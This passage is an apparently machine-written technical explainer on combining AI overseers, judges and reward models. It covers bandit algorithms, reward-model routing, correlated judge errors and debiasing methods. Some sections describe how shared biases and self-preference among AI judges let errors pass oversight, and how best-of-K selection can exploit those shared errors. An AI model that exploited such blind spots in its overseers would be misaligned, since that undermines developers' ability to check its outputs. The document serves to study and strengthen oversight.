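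An equal-weight average can be computed without knowing any right answers. It isn't guaranteed to match the best overseer, and many bad overseers would outvote one good one. But when the overseers are similarly accurate and make independent mistakes, it does nearly as well as learned linear weights could.

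## Learning the weights from partial feedback

Hedge lowers every overseer's weight according to its loss, so the aggregator needs every overseer's loss in every round. Running ten reward models on an answer takes ten times the computation of running one, so a developer may run only one and learn at most that model's loss. The aggregator then has to try an overseer to learn how well it does, and trying a bad one causes mistakes. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who chooses among slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine just played.

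### Exp3

Exp3 is Hedge run on estimated losses. Each round has four steps.

1. The aggregator draws one overseer, with probability $p_{t,k}$ equal to its weight.
2. It follows that overseer's verdict and learns its loss $\ell_{t,k}$, which lies between 0 and 1.
3. It estimates the loss of every overseer as

$$\hat\ell_{t,k} = \begin{cases} \ell_{t,k}/p_{t,k} & \text{if it followed overseer } k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

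4. It multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \hat\ell_{t,k}}$ and rescales the weights to sum to one.

Dividing by the probability is called importance weighting. If the aggregator follows an overseer one time in ten, each observed mistake counts as ten, which makes up for the unobserved ones. The estimate is therefore right on average, but much noisier than the loss itself.

The regret bound shows the price of this noise. Hedge's proof still works on the estimates, but one term now depends on their average square. Since $\sum_k p_{t,k}\,(\ell_{t,k}/p_{t,k})^2\,p_{t,k}$ is at most $N$, the bound with equal initial weights is

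$$\mathbb{E}[L_T] - L_T^{(i)} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta N T}{2},$$

and the best learning rate turns the right-hand side into $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$. With 10 overseers and 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{TN \ln N}$ is about 480, or 679 with the constant. Hedge's bound with full feedback is 107.

No method can avoid the dependence on $N$. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a lower bound of $\sqrt{TN}/20$ on the regret of any method. At least one overseer gets at most $T/N$ trials, here 1,000, which is too few to tell reliably whether it is right 50% or 53% of the time.

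A developer can also consult several overseers in each round without consulting all of them. *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer, 2013) gives an algorithm that consults $M$ of the $N$ overseers in each round and achieves regret of order $\sqrt{(N/M)\,T\ln N}$ over $T$ rounds.

| Overseers consulted per round, out of 10 | Regret over 10,000 rounds, before constants |
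|---|---|
| 1 | 480 |
| 2 | 339 |
| 5 | 215 |
| 10 | 152 |

The Exp3 bound above assumes that the questions don't depend on the aggregator's earlier draws, which is false when a developer trains a model against the chosen verdicts. The 2012 survey covers this case with a more conservative variant, Exp3.P, whose expected regret is at most $5.15\sqrt{TN\ln N} + \sqrt{TN/\ln N}$. For the same 10 overseers and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 2,680, which is a weak guarantee if the best overseer makes 2,000 mistakes.

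### EXP4

EXP4 handles cases where the aggregator sees every overseer's recommendation but learns the result of only one option. For example, ten overseers might each recommend one of four candidate answers, and the developer then sends one answer to the user and finds out how it did.

1. Each overseer recommends an option, or a probability for each option.
2. The aggregator averages the recommendations by weight and draws an option from the result.
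3. It sees the loss of that option and divides it by the probability of having drawn it. The other options get an estimate of zero.
4. It charges each overseer the estimated loss of whatever that overseer recommended, then updates the weights exponentially.

The aggregator now learns from each result about every overseer that recommended the chosen answer. The regret is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln N}$, where $K$ is the number of options, so it depends on the number of overseers only through the logarithm. With 100 overseers, four options and 10,000 rounds, this is about 429, compared with 2,146 for Exp3 applied to the 100 overseers. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) proved in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that the best achievable order is $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$ when there are at least as many overseers as options, and $\sqrt{TN}$ when there are fewer.

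When exactly one of two options is right, learning whether one is right also reveals whether the other is. An aggregator that sees all the yes/no verdicts and learns whether its own was right therefore has full feedback, and Hedge's bound of 107 applies.

An option with a tiny probability can produce a huge loss estimate. The version of EXP4 in *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) prevents this by giving every option a minimum probability. *Explore no more* (2015) instead adds a small constant to the denominator of the estimate, which biases it slightly downward but allows a regret bound that holds with high probability. With 10 overseers, four options and 10,000 rounds, the regret of this method, EXP4-IX, is at most about 1,550 with 95% probability.

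The benchmark for both methods is the best single overseer, which may be poor. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead describes a method that treats the experts' advice about an option as features and learns to predict the option's reward from them. This method can therefore beat the best expert, and it can even use an expert that does worse than chance, by learning to do the opposite. It works only if the advice correlates with the outcome, positively or negatively.

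### Learning only whether the answer was acceptable

Many prompts have several acceptable answers, which changes what feedback reveals. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) compares three kinds of feedback that a learner may receive after answering: one acceptable answer, one acceptable answer plus whether its own was acceptable ("mistake-known feedback"), or the full set of acceptable answers. The benchmark is the best hypothesis in a class. Each hypothesis states the full set of acceptable answers for every question, and it counts as wrong on a question unless that set is exactly right.

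Their example has one question, repeated in every round, and three possible answers. Each of three hypotheses rules out a different answer and accepts the other two. Suppose the learner sees only one acceptable answer per round, which an opponent draws uniformly at random from the three. The learner's choices then can't depend on which other answers were acceptable. Say the learner gives answer 1 most often. The opponent can make answers 2 and 3 both acceptable whenever it shows either of them, and make only answer 1 acceptable when it shows answer 1. The hypothesis that rules out answer 1 is then wrong a third of the time, but the learner is wrong at least four ninths of the time. The regret is therefore at least $T/9$, or 1,111 in 10,000 rounds, and the average regret per round stays at or above $1/9$ however much data the learner sees.

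With the full set, a learner can keep its regret below $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6. Mistake-known feedback falls between the two. Exp3 applied to the three answers has expected regret of at most 257 in 10,000 rounds, using only one bit of feedback, which is whether the learner's own answer was acceptable.

For general classes, Pour and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{d\,|Y|\,T \log T}$ under mistake-known feedback, where $|Y|$ is the number of possible answers and $d$ measures the complexity of the class. The proof builds a large set of imaginary experts, each of which learns from a different small subset of the rounds, and runs EXP4 on them. The factor $|Y|$ is small for a multiple-choice test but makes the bound useless for free text. Pour and colleagues leave out the case where the learner sees only the bit, because the learner could then keep getting the same question wrong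 until it has tried most of the possible answers.

A developer is in the first of these situations if their records pair each prompt with one approved answer but don't show whether the system's own answer would have passed. Recording whether it would have passed can matter more than collecting more approved answers.

### Buying labels

Correct verdicts are often available but cost money, for example when a specialist has to spend an hour on each one. In label-efficient prediction, the aggregator may buy the correct verdict, called the label, in at most $m$ of the $T$ rounds. A simple and nearly optimal method is to buy the label in each round independently with probability $m/T$ and divide the observed losses by that probability. The regret is of order $T\sqrt{\ln N/m}$ if a label reveals every overseer's loss, and $T\sqrt{N/m}$ if it reveals only the loss of the overseer that the aggregator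 followed.

Ignoring constant factors, with 10 overseers and 10,000 rounds, label-efficient prediction with 1,000 labels has a regret bound of about 480, the same as Exp3. Both methods use 10,000 individual losses, but label-efficient prediction needs a correct verdict on only a tenth of the questions. It has to run all ten overseers on those questions.

When the aggregator buys also matters. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) lets the learner find out the best action before it acts, as when a moderator asks a human reviewer before deciding. The label then prevents a mistake as well as updating the weights. The bound for $m$ queries is

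$$2\min\left\{T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}},\; \frac{T^2\ln N}{m^2}\right\},$$

which is about 461 for 1,000 queries and 115 for 2,000. Doubling the budget cuts the bound by a factor of four here, compared with 1.4 for labels that arrive after the decision.

An aggregator can also focus its label requests on cases where the overseers disagree. The forecaster in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) is most likely to request a label when the weighted vote is nearly tied. In a simulation with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, its regret was only slightly higher than that of a forecaster that received every label, although it requested far fewer.

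*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) applies a purchase budget to language models. The learner sends each prompt to one of several models and predicts each model's reward as a linear function of the prompt's features. At regular intervals it buys feedback on whichever past prompt would be most informative. The table gives the regret with six models and 60,000 prompts from the public Nectar dataset.

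| Prompts with feedback | Feedback covers all six models | Feedback covers only the chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 3,583 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 2,296 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 1,568 |

Regret was 5 to 21 times as high when feedback showed one model's reward instead of all six, although the theoretical bounds differ by a factor of only about 2.4. When feedback covered one model, requesting it on informative past prompts instead of the current prompt lowered regret by 5% to 28%. When feedback covered all six, this made no consistent difference.

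### Choosing reward models during training

Developers could use these methods to decide which reward model to consult while training a language model. But developers don't learn the correct verdict after each choice, so they need some other signal to update the weights.

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) was the first to try this. It chooses one of four reward models for each batch of prompts. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, the chosen reward model ranks them, and the language model trains on the resulting pairs with DPO (direct preference optimization), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The selection rule, LinUCB, predicts each reward model's usefulness from the prompts and adds a bonus for uncertainty. *LASeR* updates this rule using the negative of the language model's training loss.

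With Llama-3-8B, LASeR's average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks was 76.3%. Using only the reward model ranked highest on the leaderboard gave 74.9%, and averaging all four models' scores gave 73.7%. On open-ended prompts, an AI judge preferred LASeR's answers 56% of the time over those of the model trained with the top-ranked reward model.

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, found that LinUCB often settled on a single reward model after a few batches. Their system, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each pair of answers. An offline router first learns from about 50,000 human-labeled pairs which reward models do well on which kinds of pair. Its estimates become the prior for Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible set of weights for each reward model from the current posterior and picks the model with the highest predicted value. A reward model with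 uncertain estimates sometimes gets a high predicted value from its draw, so the system keeps trying it. The signal for updating the posterior is again the rescaled negative DPO loss.

BayesianRouter beat each of its four reward models on all five benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it scored 75.7% against 74.5% for the best single reward model, a difference of 15 problems out of 1,319. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares the answers with those of the untrained starting model, its win rate was 63.2% against 61.9%.

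Neither system has a regret theorem, and such a theorem would concern only the training loss. A low loss means only that the language model easily learned to separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that selecting for low loss favors reward models with informative and consistent rankings. But a reward model that always prefers the longer answer is also consistent and easy to learn from. The DPO loss depends on how far training has already moved the language model toward the preferred answers, so it tends to be lower for a reward model whose rankings match those of the ones chosen earlier. On reasoning tasks, LASeR's loss has a second term, which is lower when the language model already finds the preferred answers likely. The language model therefore influences which reward model is selected on these tasks, and a reward model that shares its mistakes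 has an advantage.

Wu and Lu tested how useful the signal is by replaying 2,939 human-labeled pairs and counting how often the chosen reward model agreed with the human label. At least one of the four reward models was right on each pair.

| How the reward model was chosen | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| At random | 84.5% |
| Majority vote of all four | 85.6% |
| Thompson sampling on the training loss alone | 85.7% |
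| Best single reward model throughout | 87.7% |
| Offline router alone | 87.9% |
| Full BayesianRouter | 88.2% |

The training loss alone raised agreement by 1.2 points over random choice, but agreement was still two points below that of the best single reward model. Adding the loss to the offline router raised agreement by 0.3 points, or about nine pairs. Nearly all of the improvement over random choice came from the human labels behind the offline router. The run was short, at 2,939 pairs, so the training loss might help more in a longer one, but this is the only direct comparison with human judgment in either paper.

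A selector can choose a reward model without learning from the training run. In *RLAR* (2026), an AI agent reads the prompt, the candidate answers and descriptions of 50 reward models, then picks the reward model it predicts will judge the answers correctly. This worked better than averaging the scores of many reward models, and the average became less accurate as it included more models.

### Voting with scored answers

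The choice of signal is less of a problem when an answer key exists. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, NeurIPS 2025) learns how to combine language models by vote. Its benchmark is the best committee, which is harder to match than the best single expert. An oracle or a person scores every expert's answer in every round, so this is full feedback, although the paper calls it "full bandit feedback". If the learner can query only $m$ of the $N$ experts per round, the regret bounds grow by a factor of $N/m$.

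Their first algorithm, successive expert elimination, starts by giving all the experts equal votes. It keeps a confidence interval for each expert's accuracy, and once two intervals no longer overlap, it checks whether the committee would do better without the weaker experts. Its regret is of order $N\log T/\epsilon^2$ when every two experts differ in accuracy by at least $\epsilon$. The second algorithm gives the experts unequal votes, computing the best weights under optimistic estimates of their accuracies. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{NT\log T}$.

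With nine language models on GSM8K, the weighted vote reached 92.7% accuracy and a regret of 587, compared with 3,443 for a general-purpose bandit method. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, elimination found the best committee, which had three of the five models and an accuracy of 81.0%. The theorem for elimination doesn't explain this success, because the closest two models differed by 3.1 percentage points, which makes $N\log T/\epsilon^2$ about 48,000, far more than the roughly 10,000 rounds played.

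Both algorithms calculate a committee's accuracy from its members' individual accuracies, as if their errors were independent. Liu and Etesami state that the guarantees still hold when errors are correlated, because the algorithms use only individual accuracies. But this also means the algorithms can't distinguish three independent overseers from one overseer and two near-copies of another, even though the best committee may differ between the two cases.

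### Regret on the signal and regret on the truth

The gap between a signal and the truth can be written down exactly. Let $s_{t,k}$ be the loss that the signal assigns to overseer $k$, let $\ell_{t,k}$ be its true loss, and let $b_{t,k} = s_{t,k} - \ell_{t,k}$ be the signal's error. If the aggregator follows overseer $k_t$ in round $t$, its true regret against overseer $i$ is

$$\sum_t (\ell_{t,k_t} - \ell_{t,i}) = \underbrace{\sum_t (s_{t,k_t} - s_{t,i})}_{\text{regret on the signal}} + \sum_t (b_{t,i} - b_{t,k_t}).$$

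Exp3 and its relatives control only the first sum. The second sum vanishes if the signal has the same error for every overseer. If the signal favors a bad overseer by a fixed margin, the second sum grows in proportion to $T$, and a better bandit algorithm only settles on that overseer sooner. Suppose A is 80% accurate and B is 75% accurate, but the signal overrates B by six points. The aggregator moves to B and makes about 500 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds, even though its regret as measured by the signal stays low.

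Published regret curves can't reveal this problem if they are computed from the same signal. *ParetoBandit* (2026) reran one routing experiment with three AI judges supplying the rewards. The learner converged under all three, which shows that the algorithm works with different judges but not that any of them is right. Even the regret of random routing varied with the judge, at 106 under R1, 98 under Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 72 under GPT-4.1-mini. Wei and colleagues' figures have the same limitation because GPT-4 supplied the judgments in Nectar. Their regret of 74 means that the learner closely matched the choices GPT-4 rated best.

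*Beyond Static Bias* (2026) studies a learner that chooses among four ways of prompting a model and can consult either a cheap, weak judge or an expensive verifier. The weak judge improves with use but may remain permanently biased toward some prompts. The paper calculates regret from the verifier's scores alone.

The label-efficient bound gives a rough idea of how many verified labels would be worth buying. Learning from a free signal that favors the wrong overseer by a margin $B$ can add up to $BT$ mistakes. Learning from $m$ correct labels, bought on random questions and used to score every overseer, has a regret of about $T\sqrt{\ln N/m}$ before constants. The two are equal when

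$$m = \frac{\ln N}{B^2}.$$

With ten overseers and a margin of five percentage points, the aggregator needs about 920 labels, whether it judges ten thousand answers or ten million. With a margin of two points, it needs about 5,800. But the labels have to cover the whole period, because training changes the answers and an overseer's early record may not predict its later one.

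## Shared errors and missing ground truth

For some questions, nobody can supply a verified label at any price. The aggregator then has only the overseers' verdicts, and the main information in them is how often the overseers agree. Agreement is good evidence of accuracy when overseers make mistakes independently, but much weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes.

### What the jury theorem needs

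The case for large panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which concerns a majority vote between two options. If the voters are independent and each is right more often than chance, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows. When each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right on 89.6% of questions with three voters, 98.0% with nine and 99.96% with 25.

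When voters' errors aren't independent, we can infer little about the accuracy of the vote from the accuracy of each voter. The table describes two panels of three overseers who answer yes/no questions. In both panels, every overseer is right 80% of the time and is the lone dissenter equally often. The dissenter is always right in one panel and always wrong in the other.

| | Dissenter always right | Dissenter always wrong |
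|---|---|---|
| All three right | 70% | 60% |
| Two right, one wrong | 0% | 30% |
| One right, two wrong | 30% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0% | 10% |
| Accuracy of each overseer | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 70% | 90% |

In the panel with right dissenters, the vote is less accurate than any of its members.

### How many votes a panel is worth

For numerical scores, the cost of shared errors has a simple formula. Suppose $J$ overseers have errors $e_1, \dots, e_J$ that average zero, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two overseers' errors. The variance of the panel's average error $\bar e$ is a sum of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

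$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

As the panel grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks to zero and the second approaches $\rho$. If each error is the sum of a shared part and a private part, averaging divides the variance of the private part by $J$ but does not change the shared part.

An average of $J$ independent overseers would have variance $\sigma^2/J$. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of votes,

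$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho},$$

which can never exceed $1/\rho$ when $\rho$ is positive. The formula comes from survey sampling, and Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply it to the scores of AI judges and reward models.

The effective number describes the noise in an average and doesn't determine how accurate a vote is. In both panels in the table, any two overseers are wrong together on 10% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Both panels therefore have a correlation of 0.375 and an effective number of 1.71, but the majority is right 70% of the time in one and 90% in the other.

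### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number of votes in a panel of nine language models from seven families. The main task was natural language inference, in which the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the right answer.

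On 1,000 questions from the first dataset, MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five judges already provide 1.96, and at the same correlation, adding more judges would never raise the total above about 2.6.

To measure how much shared errors reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates as the real ones for each correct answer and difficulty level, but with independent errors. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, and the real panel 72.0%. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the real judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

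| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last dataset asks judges to choose the better of two answers, which is close to what overseers do in training.

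Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Two judges from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than two from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

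Kohli also tried to improve on a plain vote by combining the verdicts in other ways. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI, even though it used the right answers to set the weights. The best stable method on any dataset closed 10.5% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

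Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. This fits the results of weighted voting in the experiment, but a low effective number of votes doesn't prove that every other rule would fail. In the panel where dissenters are right, an aggregator with enough labels would learn to side with the dissenter and would then always be right. Nobody has shown that real judges' mistakes have a pattern this easy to exploit.

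Human panels did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across the three inference datasets. Kohli estimated these figures by drawing ten labels per question from the pool of 100 and treating the annotators as interchangeable. The comparison favors people because the annotators' majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most of them share counts as correct and any judge that avoids it counts as wrong.

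The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes aren't necessarily more independent.

### More capable models share more mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks would match a third of the time. On another with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and architecture.

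Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, since test writers include wrong options meant to tempt people. Answer keys also contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong, and in some cases where nearly all the models chose the same "wrong" answer, the test was at fault.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy directly. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure compares observed agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

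$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

Zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with capability.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and this held after adjusting for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Excluding a model from judging its own answers doesn't solve this, because a similar model will share some of its preferences.

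Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were correlated with those of "decision models", commercial systems sold for judging. The cause could be shared training data, overly literal reading or unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, but the results don't show which.

### When every overseer is wrong

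A rule that picks one of the panel's answers fails when all of them are wrong. If every answer is wrong on a fraction $\beta$ of questions, no vote or router (a system that chooses which model to follow) can be right on more than a fraction $1 - \beta$. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured $\beta$ for up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

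On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of questions. That is only 17 of 330 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. The observed rate was 7.9% on programming tasks and 12.7% on graduate-level science questions that required a written answer. On multiple-choice questions, some model in a large pool will often pick the right option by luck, which hides shared failures.

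Chen proves that pairwise correlations don't determine $\beta$ when there are three or more models. The two panels of three, for example, have the same accuracies and the same pairwise correlations, but all three overseers fail together on 10% of questions in one panel and never in the other. A developer can estimate $\beta$ directly by grading the whole panel on a sample of questions with known answers.

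A panel of models can have a high ceiling and still be of little use in practice. With 15 models on a mix of benchmarks, a perfect router would have scored 4.4 points higher than the best single model, but the routers that Chen trained achieved almost none of that gain, because it was hard to predict from the questions which model would be right.

These models answered questions, whereas an overseer usually approves or rejects an answer. On a yes/no question, an aggregator could reject a unanimous panel's verdict, but deciding when to do so would require information from outside the panel.

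### Estimating accuracy without answers

If overseers do make mistakes independently, their agreement rates are enough to work out how accurate each one is. Take A, B and C from the earlier example, who are right on 80%, 79% and 78% of yes/no questions. Suppose yes and no are equally common and each overseer is equally accurate on both. If overseer $j$ has accuracy $a_j$, then $j$ and $k$ agree with probability

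$$g_{jk} = a_j a_k + (1-a_j)(1-a_k), \quad\text{so}\quad 2g_{jk} - 1 = (2a_j - 1)(2a_k - 1).$$

With three overseers there are three such equations and three unknowns. Solving for A gives

$$2a_A - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2g_{AB}-1)(2g_{AC}-1)}{2g_{BC}-1}}.$$

The three pairs of overseers agree on 67.4%, 66.8% and 66.2% of questions. Solving for A's accuracy from these rates gives 80%, which is correct. The only other solution makes all three overseers worse than chance, and the aggregator has to assume that this is not the case.

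The Dawid-Skene algorithm, published in 1979, extends this idea to any number of overseers and answers, and to overseers who make some kinds of mistake more often than others. It repeats two calculations.

1. For each question, start with a probability for each possible answer, such as the share of overseers who chose it.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were the truth and estimate how common each answer is and how often each overseer gives verdict $v$ when the right answer is $y$. Call the second quantity $\theta_j(v \mid y)$.
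3. Recompute the probability of each answer to each question with Bayes' rule,

$$P(y \mid v_1, \dots, v_J) \propto \pi_y \prod_j \theta_j(v_j \mid y),$$

where $\pi_y$ is how common answer $y$ is.

4. Return to step 2 and continue until the numbers stop changing.

An overseer that often disagrees with the others gradually loses influence, even though no one checks the answers. But the product in step 3 treats the overseers' mistakes as independent, so it counts three copies of one judge as three independent judges. The copies also always agree with one another, which makes them look extremely reliable.

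In both panels of three, the overseers are unanimous on 70% of questions and each overseer dissents on 10%. If yes and no are equally common and the overseers treat both alike, the two panels produce the same verdicts in the same proportions, as would three independent overseers who were each right 88.7% of the time. Because the algorithm assumes independence, it fits the 88.7% figure and estimates that the majority vote is right 96.5% of the time. The real figure is 70% or 90%, depending on the panel. More verdicts would not reveal the mistake, because the independent explanation fits them perfectly.

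In Kohli's experiment, Dawid-Skene was right on 70.7% of MNLI questions, slightly below the plain vote. On AlphaNLI it was 0.8 points above.

### Modeling the shared cause

One response is to model the shared errors explicitly. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores depend on both true quality and hidden confounders, such as a shared preference for long answers. Its method for numerical scores has four steps.

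1. Compute the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how each pair of judges is related once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
2. Split this matrix into $S - L$. The matrix $S$ has few nonzero entries and captures direct links between particular judges. The matrix $L$ has low rank, meaning that a few hidden factors can account for it.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $L$, which show how strongly each factor moves each judge.
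4. Treat the strongest factor as quality and weight the judges by how strongly it moves them.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the third step recovers the factors if they are independent, differ in strength and affect the judges in sufficiently different patterns. A second version, for yes/no verdicts, requires three groups of judges whose verdicts are independent once quality and the confounder are fixed. On 12 public benchmarks, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other aggregators.

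The method could go wrong at the fourth step. If the judges agree more strongly about length than about quality, CARE will label length as quality and give the most weight to the judges whose scores depend most on length. When this seems possible, Zhao and colleagues suggest either using a few human ratings to pick the right factor or choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, look for shared biases by experiment. They rewrite an answer to change its length or formatting while trying to preserve its quality, then have the same judges score both versions. If $x$ is the list of the judges' original scores and $x'$ the list for the rewritten answer, any consistent difference $\Delta = x' - x$ reveals a bias. Averaging over $M$ pairs gives a matrix

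$$\bar G = \frac{1}{M} \sum \Delta \Delta^\top,$$

whose largest eigenvectors are the patterns of scores that the rewrites move most. VoirDire shrinks the scores along those patterns:

$$\tilde x = x - \alpha\, \frac{\bar G x}{\lambda_{\max}(\bar G)},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. It then chooses weights that preserve differences between answers but make the total insensitive to the rewrites.

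With panels of 11 or 20 small open-weight judges, VoirDire beat every other aggregator on 11 of 12 datasets. On RewardBench 2 it was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 60.5% for CARE and 57.7% for a majority vote. CARE did slightly better on a dataset of toxic comments. Eight pairs for each type of rewrite were enough to get most of the gain on numerical scores.

The method still needs some right answers, because Shin and Sala used labeled examples to choose the types of rewrite and the strength of the correction. It also addresses only the biases that someone thought to test, and the rewrites must leave quality unchanged, which is difficult when the bias is about length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that in a set of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries got better ratings, so correcting the judges for length made them worse at finding the best ones. The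 same correction helped on a dataset where length was unrelated to quality.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

The ambiguity between the two panels of three has a general form, which Afrin and Shihab prove for numerical scores. Suppose judge $j$ gives answer $a$ to a prompt the score

$$r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a),$$

where $q$ is true quality, $b_j$ is how generous the judge is on that prompt and $e_j$ is the remaining error, which averages zero over the answers. Now take any function $h(a)$ that also averages zero. Add it to true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

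$$\big(q(a) + h(a)\big) + b_j + \big(e_j(a) - h(a)\big) = r_j(a).$$

Every score stays the same, and the new errors still average zero. Any statistic computed from the scores, including the amount of disagreement, therefore stays the same too. But the panel's average error changes from $\bar e$ to $\bar e - h$.

For example, suppose $h$ is high for confident answers and low for hesitant ones. The scores can't show whether confident answers are better or whether all the judges overrate confidence. Adding more answers won't help, and neither will adding judges who share the error.

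Disagreement can even be misleading. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the judges are equally generous, the expected disagreement within the panel, measured as the variance of its scores, is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\, \frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

Adding this to the variance of the average error gives exactly $\sigma^2$, so if the size of individual errors is fixed, a panel that agrees more has a larger error in its average.

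The proof rules out only methods that add neither new observations nor new assumptions. CARE is consistent with it because it adds an assumption about which factor is quality. VoirDire is too, because it adds new observations and an assumption that the rewrites preserve quality.

### Two anchors

A developer can add an outside measure of quality, or anchor, such as a stronger judge or a human rating, but the anchor has its own errors. Suppose its score is $q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is its error. Subtracting this from the judges' scores gives each judge an apparent error of $e_j - \eta$. Because $\eta$ is the same for every judge, noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error that the judges share. If $\eta$ has variance $\tau^2$ and is independent of the judges' errors, it adds $\tau^2$ to the apparent variance of the panel's average.

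Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two anchors with errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. The developer measures the judges' errors against each anchor separately and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j - \eta_1,\; e_k - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Cov}(e_j, e_k).$$

If the anchors' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the judges' errors, the other terms vanish, leaving the judges' true covariance, including the part due to shared errors.

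These are strong conditions for AI anchors. If both anchors have exactly the same blind spot as the judges, subtracting them removes the shared error from the measurements, so the panel appears to have none. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. They found that the rankings of two AI anchors from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

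The method also needs a lot of data. In a test on grade-school math, where a program could check the answers, 80 pairs of answers gave a variance estimate of about 0.017, with a sampling-error margin of 0.61. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful result would take about 100,000 pairs. Their paper also bounds how much best-of-K selection can exploit a shared error, but using that bound requires knowing this hard-to-measure variance.

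### How many labels a judge can save

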